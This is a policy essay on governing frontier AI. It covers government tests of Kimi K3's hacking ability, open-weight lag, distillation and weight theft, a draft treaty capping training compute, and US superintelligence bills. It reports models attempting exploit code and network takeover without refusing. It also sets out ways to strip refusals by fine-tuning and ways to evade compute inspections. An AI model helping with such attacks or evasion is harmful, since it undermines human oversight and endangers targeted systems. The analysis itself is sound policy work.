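### What the testers found in Kimi K3

Even a durable safeguard can make little difference if the developers of the strongest open-weight models do not use it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

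Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it completes between triggering a flaw and taking control of the target. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models reached on about 20 flaws.

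The attack on the simulated company network required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a path for the attacker, so one success shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network when someone gives it a way in.

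The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of those companies would have used the models with classifiers in place, whereas anyone using Kimi K3 could get the same help as the testers without special access. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was no more restrictive. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

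An American or British law requiring built-in limits would not bind either company in its home country. The law could forbid local firms to use the models, but that would do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy. The hardware needed to run the models is a somewhat better barrier. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it in memory requires about ten H200 chips. That is impractical at home, but anyone can rent such machines.

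### How soon a restricted ability appears elsewhere

If open-weight developers leave out the limits, a restriction on closed models keeps an ability out of general reach only until an open-weight model catches up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this delay from an index of general ability by counting the days between each open-weight model and the first public closed model that scored at least as high. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, has separate estimates for general ability and hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks.

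| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
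| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so lags based on public tests are probably too short. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

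Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the US government restricted in June, came out on 9 June. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the same index, on 4 November, 148 days later. Amazon, whose report had set off the shutdown, published a model at about Fable 5's level on 1 December. These are general scores, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may well be worse at the hacking that alarmed officials. But even a permanent shutdown of Fable 5 would have kept a model of its general ability out of circulation for less than five months.

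AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed by July 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate, which is based on different tests, does not show it narrowing further. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

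### Copying and stealing a stronger model

A laboratory that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's operator can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but the individual questions may look like an ordinary customer's.

The copy can learn only from the stronger model's outputs. If a classifier sends hacking questions to a weaker model, a rival that collects the answers gets the weaker model's answers. This could be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at advanced hacking than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also names distillation as a possible explanation. It is equally possible that Moonshot cared less about hacking or had too few chips to train for it.

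Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own design work. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is decent evidence that Chinese laboratories can do more than copy. Moonshot may still have done some copying, because the defences may not stop all distillation and answers collected earlier remain useful.

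Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag. The thief would have the whole model, without the external classifiers, and could fine-tune away its refusals. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A company that doesn't share its weights is safer, but still has to protect them from intruders and its own staff.

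A model's large file size makes it a little harder to steal. Copying a 1.4-terabyte model would take about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it would take 16 days, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing. Such a limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, but it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

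### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something similar. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) says he thinks the agencies have concluded that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

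Preparation time helps defenders only if they have the models. Project Glasswing's members lost at least two weeks of access to Mythos 5 in the June shutdown, a sizeable part of a lead of four to seven months.

The fix for a flaw also has to reach users. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix before the update arrives on people's computers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A browser maker may be able to respond by shipping updates sooner. Hospitals and factories often can't, because they have to test an update before installing it on equipment that must not fail. A third of trusted web servers still accepted export-grade keys fifteen years after the law stopped requiring them, so some organisations will fail to update even if they have months to do it.

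When an open-weight model matches a closed one, it may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A foreign bank that bought a strong cipher in 1999 had no further need of an American one, because a good cipher can stay secure for decades. A downloaded model, however, stays as capable as it was at release while closed models keep improving. Restricting the newest closed models can therefore keep giving defenders a lead of some months, as long as the gap between open and closed models persists. A fixed ceiling on a particular ability gives them that lead only once, because after an open-weight model passes the ceiling, it limits only people who obey the law.

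Governments may also find it easier to slow the suppliers of AI models than the suppliers of encryption. Hundreds of foreign companies offered encryption products in 1999, but only a handful of laboratories publish models near the frontier.

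## A treaty cap on training compute

National limits do not bind foreign laboratories, but a treaty could, if every country with many AI chips accepted the same limit. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of training compute, protect whistleblowers and start negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers superhuman AI a grave risk to human survival, has since drafted a detailed agreement of the same kind. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the same limits.

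The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability, so the draft limits training compute and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

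### What the draft forbids

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who are present at the data centre, see the code and training data, and check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using existing models, including those that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, but cannot train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

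Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would then station inspectors at the site or move the chips to a site that already has inspectors. The owners could still use the chips to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the treaty generally could not buy them. The draft also bans research that would undermine the cap, including work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

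The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives these powers to an international agency whose 15-member council makes most decisions by majority. The two-country design needs fewer governments to agree, but either country could block a decision against itself.

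### How large a run reaches the cap

Developers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

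6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is almost exactly the cap.

The draft counts the operations that chips actually perform, so for a model that uses only some of its weights at a time, the rule should count only the weights used for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion weights, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give. Using all 671 billion would make the result about 18 times too high.

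This cap would have made V3 illegal, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations and that the compute for such runs grows about fivefold a year. Leading laboratories would therefore have to shrink their runs at least a hundredfold, to the size they were about three years earlier.

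At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, a training run at the cap would cost roughly $1.7 million at V3's efficiency and less than $600,000 under the draft's more optimistic assumptions. Small companies could afford that, so the treaty would have to deter many more developers than the handful at the frontier.

Other proposals set the ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that name a figure: one sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. People who all want a cap disagree by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as their reason for choosing a low number. That is sensible if a mistake could be fatal, but the treaty would then ban many harmless models.

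### How better methods erode the cap

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations can do after two years what 9 × 10²⁴ did before. Scher and colleagues use that rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft, and one of the estimates he cites comes from another of its co-authors. But even the lowest of these rates would be a serious problem for a fixed cap.

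| Yearly fall in compute needed | Earlier run that 10²⁴ operations would match after two years | Time until 10²⁴ operations match an earlier run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because progress is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two direct methods. Researchers can look for newer models that match an older model's ability with less compute, or that achieve more with the same compute. Both methods require pairs of comparable models, and there are few of these.

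The efficiency gained from better methods also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain may have been only about 20-fold for very small models, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. Some methods help only in large runs, so a cap might also slow progress in methods by preventing developers from using them. This favours the treaty, though 10²⁴ operations is still far above the sizes at which the gains were small.

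Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals almost two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year, and another such discovery could come with little warning.

To stay equally strict, a compute cap has to fall over time, whereas the 40-bit limit on encryption had to rise. If training became three times as efficient each year, after two years the 10²⁴ limit would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³, and the largest unregistered cluster allowed from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Inspectors would soon be looking for single computers. The treaty's director-general could change the numbers at once in an emergency, but after thirty days either the United States or China could veto the change. Scher and colleagues think the only lasting solution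 is to stop the research, because otherwise consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous.

### What a count of training operations misses

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to good answers. The draft counts this as training, but the six-times rule leaves out the operations used to produce the attempts. Those operations make up much of the computing, and a monitor could mistake them for ordinary use of a finished model. Unless the treaty's annexes clearly counted them, a developer could do a great deal of extra training within the cap.

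The limit on retraining old models is also high. Researchers who tried to teach biology to filtered models with 6.9 billion weights used 305 million tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The draft would allow almost 8,000 times as much computation, and a run 790 times as large would not need approval. The limit would stop a laboratory from making an old model much stronger in general through computing power alone, but not from restoring a dangerous skill that the model's maker had tried to remove.

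Distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers, lets the new model benefit from compute that isn't counted towards its own total. Many models above the cap are already public, and a developer could train a smaller model on their answers while staying under 10²⁴. Inspectors could refuse to approve such data for runs above 10²², if they could recognise it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests checking training data for text written by AI, but notes that methods of proving which data a developer used need more research.

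A finished model can also do more if it works longer on each question. The cap does not count this extra computing because it does not change the model's weights, although the draft would ban research into better ways of using it. Barnett points out that a dangerous result requiring an enormous amount of extra computing would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. But this would not apply to a model that is dangerous without much extra computing, because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, even though training one may take 10,000 to 100,000.

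For this reason, the treaty's success depends heavily on when it starts. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research to speed up the creation of a superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since. If a model that could do so already existed when the treaty took effect, inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as what they trained. Deleting the model would not remove the need for this monitoring, because no government could prove to another that it had kept no copy.

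Developers could also split a run among several sites. Seven clusters of 15 H100s would each be too small to require registration, but together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four months if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster. It also limits the memory of an unregistered cluster to that of 16 H100s, which makes it harder to train a large model on scattered sites. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish ways of training with less communication between sites, so this kind of evasion is likely to become easier.

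### Finding hidden chips

The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the cap and 10²⁶ operations, about the scale of the largest training runs by 2025. The times are for chips running at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume. The site descriptions come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size in H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | What might reveal it |
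|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | A huge site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Cooling towers beside a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Nothing visible from outside |

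Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. In an open-source test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of other commercial buildings, so a row of towers beside a modest building is unusual. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use ordinary air-cooled equipment, which needs no cooling tower.

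Electricity records can reveal a building that draws the same large load day and night. Bitcoin mines, paper mills, chemical plants and aluminium smelters also do this, and a government could hide its chips inside one of them. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter, which is more practical than it sounds because there are not that many. Inspecting every site with a 100-kilowatt load would be much harder, because that load is normal for a medium-sized business and there are millions of those.

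Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They estimate that further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those may well belong to ordinary small firms. But Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need only a small share of the missing chips.

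Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods, so a secret run of 10²⁴ operations would not in itself be a disaster. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would matter more, and it currently takes about 10,000 H100s four months, which is roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. After two years of threefold annual progress, about 1,100 chips could reach the same ability in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be deliberately concealed even today, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

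Whistleblowers would therefore be very important. A secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might report it. The draft offers informants asylum and protection for their families. Whistleblowing would work best against a large project in a fairly open country, and worst against a small team of loyal officials.

### Checking the declared sites

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare a developer's declaration with what the chips could have done. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, its chips could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in that time. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies that they ran at about a third of that speed, a plausible rate. If a developer declared a tenth as many operations for the same chip-hours, inspectors would want to know how the rest of the chip time was used.

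Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would rerun the declared code and data from one copy to see whether they arrived at the next. This would catch a false description of a declared run, but not an undeclared run. To detect undeclared runs, inspectors would measure power use and network traffic at the site. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users does, so slow network cables could prevent training while still allowing the chips to answer users. Reinforcement learning and low-communication training both weaken that distinction.

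The tools for such checks are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that those available now are of limited use for that purpose. The on-chip controls that Nvidia and others have discussed are mostly in the first group. Until better tools exist, the draft would keep inspectors at the sites and require any chips they could not check to be switched off. This fallback is reliable, but businesses would lose the use of those chips, and governments would be under pressure to accept weaker assurances.

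The draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, but only if the whole council agrees. Since the council would at first consist of the United States and China, each could refuse an inspection of its own territory. The variant with a 15-member council requires only a majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a country refuse such an inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to compensate for the veto, and a refusal would itself arouse suspicion, but either country could still block an inspection when the other most needs reassurance.

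### The ban on research

A ban on research into better methods has to work against people with very little equipment. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The treaty would leave clusters of twice that size unregistered, so a group could do the banned research on chips it was allowed to keep.

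The ban may still slow progress. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a secret group would have trouble finding out which. The approved list of methods would also prevent anyone from openly using a forbidden idea in a run of more than 10²² operations. Few people can advance the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime and lost its funding.

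Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement would take at least ten years instead of one. The guess is very rough, and the remaining researchers might be unusually able and determined. But even an imperfect ban that slowed improvement this much would make the cap far more durable.

The record of controlling ideas is mixed. Scher and colleagues include the old American rules on exporting encryption among their precedents. This is an awkward choice, because strong encryption spread despite those rules and despite US government secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications related to cryptography. Scher and colleagues accept that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

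Nuclear secrecy is a more encouraging case. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The courts never settled whether the law was constitutional. Still, few countries have built nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are much harder to obtain than design information. The treaty would rely on restricting chips in a similar way, but the comparison becomes weaker as better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a capable model.

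A ban on AI research would meet legal resistance in the United States, where courts have held that the First Amendment protects source code. The draft would stop people from publishing or even teaching prohibited research. The ban's scope would also be hard to define. The draft permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis, but a more efficient way to train a diagnostic model may also work for a general one. A cautious official would forbid research on such methods, and the public would lose some medical advances.

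Enforcing the ban could be intrusive. Scher's 28 possible measures include interviews, software that monitors researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban. AI systems that do research would make verification even harder, because a secret project would need only a capable model and some unmonitored chips rather than scarce human experts.

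### Chip factories and political will

The best answer to these doubts is still that few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that only ASML makes the lithography machines for them, and that two or three companies dominate the market for their specialized memory. Inspectors could watch the few factories and follow each new chip to a declared site. Since AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, a secret stock would become less useful if its owner could not replace it.

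The argument is strong for new chips, although tracking them would not help with chips already sold, and China is building its own chip factories.

Rule-breakers, including countries that never signed, would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their data centres. Scher and colleagues compare this with the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. The threat might deter a small country but would be much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the chips. The draft lets both keep their data centres, and a country that broke away with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, but one planning to build a superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger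 options, such as switches that let each power disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

Obeying the treaty would also have drawbacks. Countries would give up the benefits of stronger models, and investors would lose money on data centres built to train them. The United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and consider them worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. A government that thought the risk much smaller could reasonably decide otherwise.

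Scher and colleagues also concede that their plan may rely too heavily on AI continuing to need huge amounts of training compute. They thought the plan would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, developers can already train a model under the draft's cap that would have needed about three times as much compute when the draft was published in November 2025, so some of its safety margin is gone.

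They also acknowledge that the political will was missing as of mid-2025, when neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. Their plan therefore begins with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials and exchanges of information about large data centres. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now and require location checks on new ones. Governments would need these records to enforce export controls anyway, so this part of the plan could be worthwhile even if they never agree on a cap.

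## Bills that would ban or slow AI by its capabilities

Several members of the US Congress want to limit what AI can do, rather than cap training compute as the draft treaty would. One of their bills would ban any system that equals humans across many tasks, and another would let officials limit how fast a laboratory's systems improve. None is close to becoming law. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

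### Five bills compared

The oldest of the five is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million at $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, so the minimum fines would exceed the cost of the run in less than six months. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could fail every test and still sell the model.

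The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, is much stricter. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then submit a plan before starting work and need final approval before public release. Individuals who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* explains as forced shutdown and legal dissolution.

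*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

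| Bill | What it would forbid | Who would test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Deploying a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations without joining the programme | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying a superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |
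| SAFE AI Act | Deploying a model, even internally, that fails federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Civil penalties, a blocked release, liability for harm to others |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Independent verification organisations | A blocked release |
| FRONTIER Act | Releasing a model that the government has blocked | Independent verification organisations | A blocked release |

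Of the three newer bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of progress. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. S. 2938 would start sooner, giving the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme.

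The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's key terms. A rule based on that term would depend on how well a developer controls a model, so a very capable model could be legal if its safeguards were good enough.

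### Whether the ban covers models already on sale

The main definition in H.R. 10538 covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

Read literally, the main definition probably covers products already on the market, because leading models write, translate, program and pass exams at least as well as most people. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, which is enough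 to meet the definition's "match or exceed" wording.

OpenAI's lawyers would ask which humans a model must match to count as a superintelligence under the bill. Suppose testers choose 100 tasks, and a model equals the average adult on 90, a typical professional on 60 and the best expert on 10. The model is a superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but clearly not if it is the best expert. If the standard is a typical professional, the answer depends on whether 60 tasks out of 100 are "a broad range".

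Press reports made the ban sound narrower than it is. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call both describe it as covering AI that exceeds human ability. The sponsors initially did the same. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence". These descriptions leave out human-level AI, which the bill also covers.

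Most of the wording resembles a definition in S. 2938, but that definition adds two conditions. The system must work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, and it must be potentially able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. S. 2938 also requires human-level performance in "most" domains, while H.R. 10538 requires it only in a broad range.

S. 2938 also uses its definition only to tell officials what to study, so loose wording leads at worst to some unnecessary data. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves contrary to its programming, which describes an ordinary bug. H.R. 10538, by contrast, attaches a prison sentence to a looser definition.

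The sponsors don't intend to outlaw every good chatbot. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a court would normally read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Congress could fix most of the problem by restoring the other two conditions and naming a comparison group. But a narrower definition would also bring systems under the ban later. If the ban covers a system only once it is capable of escaping human control, officials may not learn that it qualifies until it is hard to stop.

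Perhaps for this reason, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. These abilities would appear before superintelligence, but they are also broad categories. A model that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, and a programming model that can edit the software it runs in can arguably modify its own functions. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to fix such a model. But the experiments on open-weight models suggest that removing an ability is much harder than teaching a model to refuse to use it.

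### Bans defined by a result

Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Someone enriching uranium can measure the share of uranium-235 at any moment, and by convention uranium is highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. A developer starting a training run can't measure the model's abilities, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer might therefore commit a serious crime if the model turns out more capable than expected.

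Lawyers would call this a problem of fair notice. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide for themselves what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it made judges estimate the danger of an imaginary ordinary version of a crime.

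The same decision helps the other side, because the Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to something a person actually did. Testing an actual model against human performance is closer to applying a standard to real conduct. The clause about models that someone could "easily" modify is more vulnerable, since a judge would have to imagine both the modification and the resulting system. American courts have also long accepted that the law may sometimes punish people for misjudging a matter of degree. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint about the criminal provisions of antitrust law.

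A well-drafted ban could also reduce the risk to developers who can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do. According to the sponsors' summary, the ban would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" it. An attempt normally requires intent, so a developer who crossed the line by accident might lose the model without going to prison. The requirement to submit plans in advance would also help if approval protected developers who followed their plans. During training, the developer could test saved copies of the model and stop at a score safely under the limit. The margin would have to be large, because later training and better tools can add a lot of ability to a model that looked safe halfway through.

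According to Sanders's office, Meta has said that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. If a company can recognise that level of danger when applying its own policy, it can't easily argue that a law could never describe it. The company can fairly answer that it may revise its own threshold when a test proves misleading, whereas a defendant is bound by the wording of the statute.

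### Test scores as evidence

A law about a "broad range" of tasks could lead officials to average many tests into one index. Suppose the limit is an average of 80 over five tests, and a model scores 90 on each. If the developer weakens the model in one harmless subject so that it scores 30 there, the average falls to 78 and the model becomes legal with its dangerous skills intact. The export rule for chips prevents this by counting only a chip's highest score. But a limit on an AI program's highest score across many tests would ban any program that was excellent at one thing, including a chess program.

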